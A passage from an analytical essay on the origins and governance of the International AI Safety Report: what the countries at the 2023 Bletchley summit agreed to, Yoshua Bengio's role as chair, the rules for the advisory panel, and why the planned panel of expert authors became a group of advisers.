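But the paper's introduction states that the government believes more research into AI risk is needed, and that the paper explains why. The paper concentrates on evidence for risks and reaches the same conclusion. This is in tension with the notice at the top that the paper does not represent government policy. An independent assessment has to be free to find that a danger is smaller than people feared, or that money would do more good elsewhere.

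The paper's wording is also inconsistent in at least one important place. In the body, rapid progress is "likely to continue for several years", but in the conclusion, the trends behind it "will continue for the next several years". IPCC delegates would probably have debated the change from "likely to" to "will" at length. Eight outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio, commented on the paper, but the same notice states that it does not represent their views. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, but this paper includes no such record, so readers cannot check how objections were handled.

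Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, claimed in the UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* that Britain was the first country "to formally summarise the risks" of frontier AI. But a summary by one government is open to challenge in a negotiation, because an official from Brazil or India could accept every study it cites and still ask who chose those studies. Experts nominated by other governments would have helped to address that concern, even if they had written much the same text.

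After the summit, the UK government called the discussion paper "an initial step" towards a shared understanding of frontier AI, and it gave the State of the Science report the same purpose. This is reasonable evidence that officials saw the two as parts of one effort, though no published document shows that they modelled the report on the paper. They could not have handed all of the October material to an international panel. A panel with Chinese members could summarise published studies, but Britain would hardly have let it read intelligence assessments.

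## What did the countries at Bletchley agree to?

Two texts set out what the countries at Bletchley Park agreed to. In a declaration on 1 November, they promised to cooperate on research into frontier AI. The next day Britain, as chair of the summit, issued a one-page statement recording their support for the report. Neither text created an expert panel to write the report.

### The Declaration of 1 November

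*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) deals mostly with the benefits and dangers of AI and the responsibilities of the companies that build it. Two passages come closest to what Sunak had proposed. In their agenda for cooperation, the countries promise to build "a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks and to keep it current as AI improves. They also "resolve to support an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety", which would give policymakers the best available science. The Declaration doesn't use the words "report" or "panel", or mention the IPCC.

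A network of research could take many forms. It might link laboratories that run experiments together, which is different from reviewing published research. The Declaration also lets countries work through "existing international fora", so a government could argue that its projects at the OECD already counted.

Britain's statement on the report traced it to the promise of a shared understanding and didn't mention the scientific network. A day earlier, Hemmadi (2023) had reported in *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation, new scientific network* that governments had agreed to set up the network, with the details still to come, and had reasonably guessed that it was connected with the panel Sunak had proposed the week before.

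The published results of the first day's discussions don't mention a panel either. Cuéllar, who had written the IPAIS proposal with six others, chaired the roundtable on what the international community should do. Its summary in *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries, 1 November* (UK government, 2023) gives three priorities for the following twelve months: a shared understanding of frontier AI, a coordinated approach to safety research and testing, and partnerships to spread the benefits. Governments could pursue all three in "a range of multilateral fora". The summary is only a few paragraphs long, so someone may well have raised the idea of a panel during the discussion.

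### The Chair's statement, clause by clause

The countries represented at Bletchley agreed to support the development of an "international, independent and inclusive" report, according to Britain's statement of 2 November, *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks of Frontier AI* (UK government, 2023).

The report would have a "narrowly defined scope", the latest research on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI models. This narrows the range of systems more than the range of harms. A chatbot's bias or its use in election disinformation could qualify, and Clifford told MPs a few days later that he regarded both as matters of safety. It is less clear which specialised systems qualify. The Declaration's definition of frontier AI covers some narrow systems that could cause harm, perhaps including a model built only for biology, but the statement refers only to "frontier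 AI models" and leaves the boundary to whoever writes the report.

The report would "summarise the best of existing research" and identify priorities for further work, but include no new research. Britain had already proposed in October that the experts should only review existing studies. The statement doesn't restrict them to peer-reviewed papers, so they could also use the companies' own technical reports. It also doesn't specify who decides which research is "best", which matters a great deal because so many results in the field are disputed.

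The report would inform policy at home and abroad without recommending any. This probably made it easier to support for governments that disagreed about regulation, as the United States, the EU and China did. Some participants at the summit wanted to go much further. According to the UK government's summary, several suggested that the companies' voluntary promises would eventually need legal force, and there was a proposal that developers should in some circumstances have to prove a model safe before releasing it. The participants left these ideas to later meetings, and the report could supply evidence for that debate.

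The countries agreed that the report would be delivered before the next summit, but this deadline was ambiguous because two summits were planned. South Korea would co-host a small virtual one within six months, and France would host a full one in a year. When the chair of the parliamentary committee asked Clifford whether the report was for the Korean meeting, he answered, "I think that is the plan, yes." On that schedule, the authors had about six months, whereas an IPCC cycle takes at least five years.

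The countries also agreed to only one report, where the October papers had described an annual one. One of the statement's aims is to sustain a shared understanding "as capabilities continue to increase", which a single report could hardly do for long. But no country agreed to pay for a second edition, or even to discuss one.

The report would "help inform and complement" work led by the UN, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. Britain wrote more definitely that the report's analysis "will inform" the work of the UN's new AI advisory body, a group of experts considering how the world should govern AI. This suggests a sensible division of labour, in which the report provides the evidence and the UN's experts make recommendations. But the statement gives the UN no part in choosing the report's authors or reviewing their drafts, and it includes no promise from the advisory body to use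 the report.

The other clauses concern staffing. Britain had commissioned Bengio as chair, leading academics would support him, and Britain would provide the secretariat. An "Expert Advisory Panel" of representatives from the participating countries and other partner countries would advise on the report but not write it. The statement mentions no other panel, and it includes no budget, no procedure for settling disagreements and no meeting at which governments would approve the text.

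### The ministers' meeting and China

Two weeks before the summit, the UK Government published a programme with two parallel tracks for 2 November. Sunak would meet a small group of governments, companies and experts, while Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan would "reconvene international counterparts to agree next steps". Clifford, then Sunak's representative, told MPs on 8 November that the report came out of Donelan's meeting (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

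Clifford said that Donelan's track was for countries only, that ministers from all 28 were invited, and that the report was the track's "core output". China "participated fully" and signed up to both the report and the Declaration. Sunak's track was for "like-minded countries" and dealt with security cooperation, particularly testing new models before release. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), the statement from that meeting, lists ten states, the EU and the leading AI companies, but not China.

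Reporters had trouble working out which meetings China attended. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke on the first day but was missing from the second day's public events and group photograph. The Associated Press reported that China did not attend the second day. On 3 November, the Chinese ministry told journalists that Wu had been at a ministerial meeting the day before, as Reuters reported in *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not Acknowledge* (2023). A British spokesperson declined to comment on individual countries. Reuters did not distinguish Donelan's meeting from Sunak's, and an academic comment published by the University of Southampton, *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), even placed Wu at the "closed-door government leaders' meetings".

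Clifford's version fits the evidence best. It is consistent with the October programme, the list of countries at Sunak's session, what the Chinese ministry said about Wu, and Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's remark on 1 November, before the disputed meetings, that China might not belong in some sessions for like-minded countries. Clifford's testimony appears slightly inconsistent in one place, where he first said the British team added the ministerial track after realising how much there was to discuss, then insisted that there had been no change of plan. Both can be true if the team added the track before it published the programme.

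He also denied that China had refused to join the testing agreement. He said Britain had never meant to include China, because Chinese AI companies didn't serve customers abroad and Western ones didn't serve customers in China. Governments were also discussing "quite intrusive" tests of companies' products, with security agencies involved. Reviewing existing research requires much less trust than such tests, which helps explain why China could support the report while staying outside the testing agreement.

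However, the evidence that China supported the report comes from the British. When Reuters asked why Wu had been absent from the public events, his ministry referred questions about the meeting's arrangements and outcomes to the British. Clifford had a reason to present the summit as a success, but China could easily have denied a false claim that it had joined. It is reasonable to accept that China agreed, though it is unclear how much its minister thought he was agreeing to.

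Very little of what the ministers said is public. The official account of Donelan's session, in *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries, 2 November* (UK government, 2023), has six main points, and only one is about the report. That point calls the report "an important first step" and adds that countries "should nominate representatives" to the advisory panel. The last three points are about disinformation and deepfakes, particularly in the many elections due the following year. No published record shows whether the ministers could change the statement or whether Britain presented it as finished.

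### Welcomed, supported or produced?

British officials described the agreement in at least four ways within a week. The differences matter because a country that only welcomes a report has no responsibility for it, while one that produces it might expect a say in its contents.

| Wording | Source | What it would ask of a state |
|---|---|---|
| "welcomed the UK's initiative" | UK government summary, 2 November | Public approval of a British project |
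| "agreed to support the development" | UK government statement, 2 November | Some help, of no stated kind or amount |
| "commit to working together" | UK government summary, about digital ministers | Taking part in the work |
| "agreed to produce" | Clifford, 8 November | Shared responsibility for the report |

Three of these appear in the official summary of the summit, because it also repeats the promise of support. Whoever drafted it apparently saw no conflict between them. Ministers can welcome a project, agree to support it and promise to work together on it at the same time. When the government reported to Parliament on 9 November, it returned to the weakest wording, saying that all countries in attendance had "welcomed the UK's initiative" (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

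"Agreed to support" is the most reliable wording, because the statement of 2 November was the only text written to record this agreement. Clifford's "agreed to produce" is the hardest to defend. He was speaking from memory in a long answer about the summit's achievements, and the statement makes clear that Britain alone had commissioned the report. If the 28 governments had been producing it jointly, they would probably have chosen the chair together, or at least shared the cost.

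Naming an expert was the most concrete thing a supporting country could do. Sunak told the summit's closing press conference that "every country has committed to nominate experts". The summary of Donelan's meeting, published a day later, says only that countries "should" do so. Perhaps all the ministers promised and an official chose a cautious verb, or perhaps Sunak turned a general willingness into a commitment. The Chair's statement doesn't settle it, since it describes the panel's membership without requiring any country to nominate someone.

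None of these wordings created a legal duty. Texts like these bind states under international law only if the states intend them to, and nothing in either text suggests that they did. The Chair's statement carries no signatures, sets no national contributions and provides no remedy if a country does nothing. Officials often spoke of countries "signing" the Declaration, but its published version also ends with a list of those represented rather than signatures. A government that never named an expert would have broken a political promise at most, and the project could have continued because Britain had taken on the commissioning and staffing.

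Other governments showed little public enthusiasm for the report on the day. The press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (UK government, 2023) includes statements from eight foreign governments and the European Commission, but none mentions the report. Several welcome Britain's new AI Safety Institute, and von der Leyen calls in general terms for "a well-resourced and independent scientific community". The press office may have asked them about the institute and testing, the release's main subject, so the omission doesn't mean that they opposed the report. But it is consistent with the report being easy to agree to and few ministers having thought much about it.

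### Twenty-eight countries, or twenty-nine?

Clifford told MPs that ministers from "all 28 countries" had agreed to the report. The Chair's statement lists 29 states and the European Union. The extra state is Mexico, which is on the list for the report but not the Declaration. Clifford seems to have used the Declaration's number for both.

A third list, the UK Government's list of confirmed attendees, updated on the eve of the summit, names 27 governments besides the British hosts. That again makes 28, but the governments are not all the same.

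| List | States, including the UK | Chile | Mexico | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed attendees, 31 October | 28 | No | No | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | 28 | Yes | No | No |
| Chair's statement, 2 November | 29 | Yes | Yes | No |

The other 27 states appear on all three lists. Both summit texts also list the EU and state that "countries" can include international organisations acting within their powers. The Declaration therefore has 28 or 29 participants, depending on whether the EU counts as a country.

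No published source explains why Mexico is listed as supporting the report but not the Declaration. Its representative might have arrived only for the second day, or Mexico might have been willing to support only the report. A clerical error is also possible, although the British government didn't add Mexico when it updated the Declaration in February 2025. It did add a note that New Zealand had joined the Declaration in October 2024, but the note doesn't mention the report.

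Both lists are headed "The countries represented were", so strictly speaking they record attendance. The evidence that each country supported the report is the statement's opening sentence, where Britain, as chair, speaks for all of them.

### How a report became a "global panel"

In his closing speech on 2 November, Sunak recalled his proposal, made a week earlier, for "a truly global expert panel to publish a State of AI Science report". He then announced, "Today, at this summit, the whole international community has agreed." His words suggested that the countries had agreed to create that panel.

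This is partly accurate, since there would be a report on the state of the science and a panel with members from many countries. But in October the panel was going to publish the report, and in the Chair's statement it only advises the people who write it. Sunak didn't mention that change when he announced Bengio as chair of "the inaugural report". The word "inaugural" implies a series, which the countries had not agreed to.

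"The whole international community" was also an exaggeration. More than 160 of the UN's 193 members had no part in the agreement, though the 29 states that agreed included the United States, China and India, and Clifford could fairly claim that the Declaration's supporters held most of the world's population and economic output. Sunak also said that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who was at the summit, supported the plan. But Guterres's support couldn't commit the UN's members, and the statement doesn't list the UN among those that agreed.

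The press largely repeated Sunak's version. *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* (Kinnard, 2023), an Associated Press report, listed among the results a deal to "call together a global expert panel on AI", inspired by the IPCC. The prime minister had presented the outcome in almost the same terms. The government's press release that day was more careful. It described a report led by Bengio and didn't mention a panel.

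Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, also limited his comments to the report, in remarks published by the University of Oxford (2023). He thought it could "play a role similar to the IPCC", provided that it produced findings faster. It could play that role for policymakers even though its structure was completely different. But Trager also called it a "consensus report", and the statement doesn't require the report's authors to reach a consensus, let alone the governments. Clifford told MPs the following week that the idea was inspired by the IPCC, but that officials were "slightly careful about the analogy" because in some ways it did not fit.

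## Who would write the report, and what power did its chair have?

Yoshua Bengio chose the report's writers and made the final decisions about its text. The experts whom governments nominated could comment on drafts and have their disagreement recorded, but they couldn't block anything. Britain published these rules in February 2024, three months after the summit. Until then, official descriptions of who would do what contradicted one another.

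### Why Bengio?

Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November that persuading Bengio to take the job had been an achievement for the UK. Bengio's scientific standing was the most obvious reason to choose him. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, and he led Mila, a research institute in Montréal. He also sat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a web page about the panel and its rules, mentions the seat alongside the award, so officials evidently thought it added to his authority, perhaps with governments that would have preferred the UN to do the work.

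Emran Mian, a director general at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, told the same committee that officials already knew Bengio from the advisory board of the government's AI taskforce. The head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was on the board too. Bengio had also commented on the October discussion paper. These ties made him easier to trust at short notice, but they meant that Britain had chosen one of its own advisers to chair an international report.

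Aaron Bell, one of the MPs, asked Clifford whether a report that 28 people had to agree on would be immediately out of date. Clifford answered that Britain had wanted Bengio partly because he "saw the urgency" and felt able to finish something by the next summit. Clifford expected the companies to release their next models in the summer of 2024, and hoped to have an accurate summary of the science just before then.

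People could easily object to Bengio as chair because he had already taken a side. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May he signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". By November he was in charge of a report that had to assess the evidence for such fears. In his comment on the appointment, in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, he assumes that AI systems pose risks to "our democracies and societies" and moves on to how people might reduce them.

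It would have been hard to find an equally eminent chair with no opinion. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, had dismissed the fear of extinction just as publicly, and he worked for Meta. It is therefore more useful to ask whether other people could correct the chair.

Britain's rules require the report to draw on experts with a range of views, to be clear about where experts agree, and to explain where and why they disagree. The 2024 and 2025 editions carry a notice that they do not represent the chair's views. These are sensible promises, but the chair enforces most of them himself. He picks the experts and decides whether a passage describes a disagreement fairly.

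Bengio's choices are better evidence than the promises, since he could have put together a much more like-minded team. Stuart Russell, who had also signed the extinction statement, was a senior adviser, and Geoffrey Hinton, another signatory, joined for the full report. But Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for attacking inflated claims about AI, was a senior adviser from the start. Sayash Kapoor, who had written many of those criticisms with him, later joined the writers.

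### From authors to advisers

By 2 November, the nominated experts had officially become advisers. The British summary of the summit mentioned a separate writing group, and Mila said "a diverse group of leading AI academics" would support Bengio.

Six days later, Clifford gave the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a different account, in which the panel of experts nominated by countries would in effect write the report. When Bell asked who would be in the writing group, Clifford started talking about the nominees. Bell asked whether he meant the panel or the group, and Clifford replied that the group was effectively "just a small secretariat", which would "physically type the report". Its staff would not be academic experts in AI, because the panel was "where the scientific expertise comes from". Bengio would convene the nominees, set an agenda and work with the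 secretariat to shape the result into a report.

Clifford may have misspoken. He was two days from the end of his appointment and was answering questions about an entire summit. Or the organisers may not yet have decided the panel's purpose. The rules of February 2024 confirmed that the nominees would only advise.

Public descriptions of the report still overstated the countries' role. The UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, a press release published the same day as the rules, quotes Bengio as saying that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration "will all have a hand in its writing". Under the rules, their nominees could only comment. A year later, the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* described "100 world-leading AI experts put forward by 30 countries". Those countries had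 put forward 30 of the experts, three international organisations had put forward one each, and Bengio had appointed the rest.

### The rules of February 2024

The principles and procedures of the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (UK government, 2024) run to 33 short paragraphs. They divide the work like this:

| Role | Who chooses them | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | The British government | Decides the scope, the writers and the final wording |
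| Writing group | The chair | Drafts the report |
| Senior advisers | The chair | Give the writers direction and advice |
| Expert Advisory Panel | Each country, and the UN | Comments on drafts |
| Secretariat | The British government | Organises the work, collates comments, coordinates edits |

The rules don't explain how anyone could overrule the chair or remove him.

Each country picks its own representative, and the rules require no particular qualifications. Clifford had told MPs that the nominees would come from outside government and be "largely academics", so that all countries could take part equally. But the interim report of May 2024 lists only five of the 30 national nominees with a university affiliation. At least a dozen worked for ministries or other public authorities, including the United States nominee, an official from the Department of Commerce. Officials may have been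 useful on a panel that had to interest governments in the report's findings, but they made it less purely scientific than Clifford had suggested.

Sunak said every country had committed to nominate someone. By May 2024, all 29 states listed in the Chair's statement had a nominee, and so did New Zealand.

The only rule on conflicts of interest is that the report must be open about "the interests of those contributing". It doesn't define interests, bar anyone from contributing or require contributors to stay out of a subject. Clifford had said that Britain asked for nominees without "big commercial interests", but Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony. The rule also works better for financial interests than for opinions. The list of contributors shows that Kitano works for Sony, but not that Bengio had signed a letter asking laboratories to pause.

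The report's sources don't have to be peer-reviewed, only of high quality. The Bletchley agreement didn't say who would judge which research was "best", and the rules leave that to the chair and his writers. The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), gives six criteria for quality, including that a source describes its methods clearly and discusses objections in good faith. It also puts an asterisk next to every reference from an AI company and every preprint with at least half its authors at one. This is a useful way to show readers how much of the evidence comes from the industry.

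Bengio chairs the panel, which meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. Members then receive a near-final version. Unlike the IPCC's rules, the report's rules don't set a minimum time for comments, require a review by outside experts, or oblige anyone to publish the comments and the writers' replies. The secretariat collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. This probably gives its staff some influence, since a busy chair has to rely on their summary of who objected to what.

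Bengio and the secretariat have to seek consensus within the panel. If the members still disagree after their meetings, Bengio decides. Anyone who remains unhappy with the near-final version can have their dissent noted in a footnote or an appendix.

*Policy.* The report must stay neutral and recommend nothing.

These rules were temporary. The paragraphs on roles and disputes apply only to the two editions of the first report, and the government said that it should review and update the whole text before publishing any more. The UK government's web page records one update after February 2024, on 4 July 2025, which concerns only the list of panel members. A copy of the rules from September 2025 is the same as the original. The new list, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* panel page, adds a duty that is not in the 2024 rules. It says that members "will share and promote the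 findings of the report in their own countries", though a member may have dissented from some of those findings. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a short supplement published that November, describes the panel's contribution as technical feedback only and says that the panel endorses no particular policy.

### The disputed sentence under these rules

IPCC delegates found a lot to argue about in the sentence "It is unlikely, but possible, that humanity will lose control of advanced AI." Under the British rules, a government that wanted to keep loss of control out of the report couldn't do so by delaying an outline, because the chair alone decides the scope. It could nominate a sceptical adviser, but not an author.

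The wording would be a problem for a different reason. The report has to show where and why experts disagree, and this sentence gives a single estimate as if they agreed. The writers would have to add that some researchers think loss of control is impossible and others think it likely. They could keep the word "unlikely", but the rules give it no fixed meaning, so each reader would have to guess the probability.

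A nominee who thought the whole subject was speculation could say so at a panel meeting. Bengio would then have to look for wording that everyone accepted. If he found none, he could keep the disputed sentence, and the nominee could publish a short objection at the back of the report. The nominee couldn't hold out for blander wording, as an IPCC delegation can, so the only pressure left would be the embarrassment of a published dissent.

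The interim report is less definite than the imagined sentence. It records "broad consensus" that the general-purpose AI of the time could not cause a loss of control. On future systems, experts disagreed about how plausible such scenarios were, when they might happen and how hard it would be to prevent them. The longer chapter calls the likelihood "highly contentious" and warns that expert opinion can't replace research. It also points out that permanently losing control of some systems need not be a catastrophe, since computer viruses have spread for decades without bringing down the internet. It cites the extinction statement as a sign of concern among researchers, but doesn't mention there that the chair signed it.

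The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came eight months later and is more specific. It covers "the next several years" and describes three positions: that loss of control is implausible, that it is likely, and that it is a risk of modest likelihood which deserves attention because it would be so severe. This is better than the interim version because a minister can see how far apart the experts are. But it doesn't give the number of experts who hold each view, so the minister can't tell whether "some" means a handful of people or half the field.

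Neither edition gives its own probability of extinction. IPCC delegates might have settled on similarly diluted wording, but here no government could have forced it. Disagreement among scientists can also weaken a report's wording. The lack of a probability also counts against the fear that Bengio would use his final say to impose his own views, at least on extinction, where he had the most reason to.

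### The interim report of May 2024

Bengio met his deadline, and the interim report came out on 17 May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. By then the project had been renamed twice, from "State of the Science" to the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety in February, and later to the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI.

| | Interim report | First full report |
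|---|---|---|
| Published | 17 May 2024 | 29 January 2025 |
| Experts, by its own count | 75 | 96 |
| Writers, with the scientific lead | 17 | 30 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 |
| Panel members | 32 | 33 |
| Who nominated the panel | 30 countries, EU, UN | 30 countries, EU, UN, OECD |
| Company reviewers | None | 14 |

(The total of 96 includes Bengio and the total of 75 apparently doesn't.)

He used his power over the scope early. Britain had commissioned a report on frontier AI, but the interim report covers "general-purpose AI", which it defines as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. In practice it concentrates on systems at least as capable as the best of early 2024, so the two terms cover mostly the same models. The new definition also settles a question the Chair's statement had left open, by including models that handle many tasks within a single field, such as structural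 biology. The list of harms is long for a report with a "narrowly defined scope", and includes lost jobs, copyright, privacy and energy use as well as weapons and loss of control. Extinction, which some critics had expected to be the report's subject, is a small part of it.

In a note at the end, Bengio explains that he excluded private-sector contributions to avoid conflicts of interest. This went further than the rules required. It was also somewhat at odds with the presence of Sony's Kitano on the panel, though he was there to represent Japan. Bengio acknowledges that the exclusion had a drawback, because companies had driven most of the recent progress and did some of the research on risk.

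Only one of the 32 panel members used the right to dissent. Ciarán Seoighe, then at Science Foundation Ireland, a state research funder, had two notes in a section called "Differing views". In the first, he complained that the tone was too negative. He accepted that the text described the future as open, but worried that its language made the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would therefore take the report less seriously. In the second, he asked for future editions to cover AI's effects on education, democracy and the information people rely on, as well as the range of regulatory approaches. He also called the absence of human rights assessments "a significant omission".

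In his two notes, Seoighe objected to the report's emphasis and gaps but did not dispute any scientific finding. These were matters of judgement, which the rules left to the chair. The notes show that a nominee could criticise the report plainly within the report itself without delaying it.

It is hard to know why the other 31 panel members did not dissent publicly. Some were probably satisfied. Yi Zeng, the Chinese nominee, said in the UK government's press release *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* that the writers had incorporated his major suggestions "from the beginning to the final version". A press release is unlikely to quote unhappy panel members, but his remark is specific, and Bengio also wrote that the panel had shaped the scope before it commented on the full draft. Others may have thought that a public dissent wasn't worth the trouble over an interim text that its writers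 described as rushed.

The disagreements among the scientists are easier to see because they appear throughout the text. Some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, and others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. Many economists expected new jobs to make up for the lost ones, while a few took seriously the possibility that wages would collapse. The contributors state that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Computer Weekly headlined its article *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. The interim report also gives reasons for some of the disagreement, as the rules require. People differ about the risks partly because they expect different things about how fast AI will improve, how society will respond and whether that response will work.

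The text departs from neutrality on policy at least once. Its conclusion invokes the precautionary principle to argue that consensus and resources for tackling the risks are urgently needed. Few governments would object to that, but the precautionary principle is a contested view about how to act under uncertainty, and spending money on a problem is a policy. Delegates at an IPCC approval session would probably have caught the sentence. Someone who distrusted Bengio's neutrality would also have looked for a sentence like this.

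### The first full report, January 2025

The full report was due in the last quarter of 2024 and came out on 29 January 2025, in time for the Paris summit. It had its present title, with the older one as a subtitle. Bengio had reversed his decision about companies, and 14 of them reviewed the text, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. OpenAI isn't on the list of reviewers. Nineteen civil society and research organisations also sent comments.

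The UK government states on the report's official web page, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". This can't be literally true, because the same page describes "valuable input" from industry leaders, and a panel that included serving officials advised on the drafts. The government presumably meant that neither companies nor states could dictate the text, which fits both the rules and Bengio's statement that Britain had agreed to give the scientists "complete independence". Without the comments and the replies, outsiders can't check what a company asked for or whether it got it.

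The contents page lists no section of differing views. A dissenting member could still have had a footnote, but nothing as prominent as the page Seoighe had in May. His complaint about tone may have had some effect. The key findings now include the line "AI does not happen to us" and warn that uncertainty about AI can make people fatalistic, which was close to his own worry. The interim report had made a similar point more briefly, so the writers may have done this without his influence. His other requests had less effect. No heading mentions education or human rights, and the chapter on managing risk still deals with technical approaches.

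Seoighe seemed reconciled to the result. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’*, he said the report acknowledged AI's benefits, but that its purpose was to address "what can go wrong?" and leave policymakers to decide what to do.

The clearest sign of the chair's power in the full report is a note that Bengio added near the front. The writers had finished on 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had done much better than earlier models on hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio described the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and wrote that the trends behind them "could have profound implications for AI risks". He asked readers to bear this in mind throughout the report, and footnotes to the key findings refer back to the note.

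The chair wrote the note carefully, acknowledging that there was no evidence yet of o3's effects in the real world and that the model might also help protect against misuse. Without the note, the report would have left out the biggest AI result of the previous month and looked out of date on the day it was published. The IPCC has no comparable way to add a last-minute finding. But the pace of progress was one of the questions the contributors disagreed on most, and readers got the chair's own interpretation, written in the first person, before everyone else's. The rules gave him the final say on content and didn't clearly require him to show the panel a late addition.

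## Why was the panel model dropped?

No government has published its reasons for turning the expert panel that Sunak proposed into a group of advisers. The best-documented British concern is speed, which explains only part of the change.

The table compares the IPAIS outline by Suleyman and colleagues, the October papers that Milligan and Deutsch described, Sunak's speech of 26 October, the Chair's statement of 2 November from the UK government, and the rules it published in February 2024.

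| Design | Who owns it? | Who writes? | Who approves the text? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPAIS | A new, independent organisation | Experts from around the world | Not stated | No end date, with regular assessments |
| October papers | Not stated in press reports | Academics whom countries nominate | Not stated in press reports | A report every year |
| Sunak's speech | Not stated | Experts whom countries and organisations nominate | Not stated | One report mentioned |
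| Chair's statement | Britain, which commissions the report | Academics working with Bengio | Not stated | One report, before the next summit |
| 2024 rules | Britain, which also holds the copyright | Writers whom Bengio appoints | Bengio | Two editions in 2024, nothing fixed after that |

The nominees lost the most. In October they were going to write the report, and by February they could only comment on it.

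The annual cycle disappeared for a shorter time. Sunak's speech and the Chair's statement each mention a single report, but the February rules required the secretariat to explore options for more after 2024, and a second full report came out in February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes a report series mandated by the nations at Bletchley, although they had agreed to support only one report.

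Britain had never clearly offered a standing body, so it is harder to say that it gave one up. Under the February rules, even the advisory panel's membership is reviewed after each summit.

### Did anyone decide to drop it?

"Dropped" may be too strong. On 8 November, six days after the Chair's statement, Clifford, one of the summit's two chief organisers, still told MPs that the nominees would supply the report's scientific expertise and that a secretariat would type it up. If ministers had deliberately taken the writing away from the nominees, he either hadn't heard or explained it badly.

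British officials never announced a change of plan either. Sunak told the summit that the international community had agreed to his panel. In February 2024, the UK government published principles that limited the nominees to giving advice. In a press release that day, it said the principles were inspired by best practice at bodies such as the IPCC. Bengio also wrote in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the IPCC had inspired the project. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that 30 countries had "decided to create this panel".

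Officials may have wanted a summary of the science that many governments would take seriously, and treated the nominees' exact role as a detail to settle later. Or they may have known that the role had shrunk and kept the more impressive description. The record doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Nothing in the summit's published texts, Clifford's testimony, Sunak's speeches or Bengio's accounts documents a veto. This is only weak evidence that nobody objected. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he would not discuss the content of negotiations "for obvious reasons". A government could have complained about the panel between the papers of 16 October and the statement of 2 November without leaving a public trace.

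Jonathan Black, Sunak's other representative for the summit, should know more. So should Henry de Zoete, who was the prime minister's adviser on AI and led Britain's work on the event, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. De Zoete and Bengio, with 28 others, co-wrote *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025). Its abstract counts the report among the early successes and calls the series "an improvised sequence of summits", but doesn't mention the October panel. "Improvised" would also describe the plan for the nominees, which made them authors in October, advisers on 2 November, and apparently authors again on 8 November. A memoir by Black or de Zoete, or an interview with either, could still change this account.

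The nominees seem to have accepted their smaller role. The UK government (2025) says the chair and the advisory panel agreed on the rules. Pouget and colleagues say Britain drew up those rules unilaterally, so perhaps the panel approved a finished draft. The one published dissent, from Ireland's nominee, was about the report's tone and gaps, not who should write it.

There is no direct account of why the panel model was dropped, so this section grades the evidence for each explanation. A reason is documented if an official text or a participant gives it, reported if it comes from a journalist or another outsider, and inferred if it only fits the circumstances.

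### The six-month deadline

Clifford gave the main testimony on speed. When Aaron Bell suggested that the report would be out of date at once, he replied that this concern was behind the push to hold the next summit after six months instead of twelve, and that arranging it had been "a bit of a coup". He had already explained the hurry to the committee. GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, he expected the models of 2024 to have 10 to 100 times that investment behind them, and neither governments nor the companies could say in advance what such models would be able to do.

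The record therefore shows that Britain wanted a report quickly and chose Bengio partly because he was willing to deliver one by the next summit. But Clifford gave these as reasons for the timetable and the choice of chair. He never said that the nominees would have been too slow as authors. Bell's question gave him an obvious chance to say so, and he had just told Bell that the nominees would provide the expertise.

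The deadline was also partly Britain's choice. In mid-October, officials were planning an annual report, which could have come out for only every second one of their six-monthly meetings. The Chair's statement instead required a report before the next summit.

Waiting for governments to choose the authors would have been risky with so little time. Britain published its list of nominees on 1 February 2024, three months after the summit, and the interim report came out on 17 May. If the nominees had been the authors and nobody could start without them, they would have had fifteen weeks to plan, write and check the whole text. Bengio could recruit colleagues with the skills the report needed as soon as he had the job.

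The deadline is probably the best explanation for why the nominees didn't write the report, but this is an inference. Britain could still have let Bengio start with his own team and added the nominees as authors when they arrived. The deadline also doesn't explain why the rules excluded them from drafting the full report as well, which wasn't due until the end of 2024.

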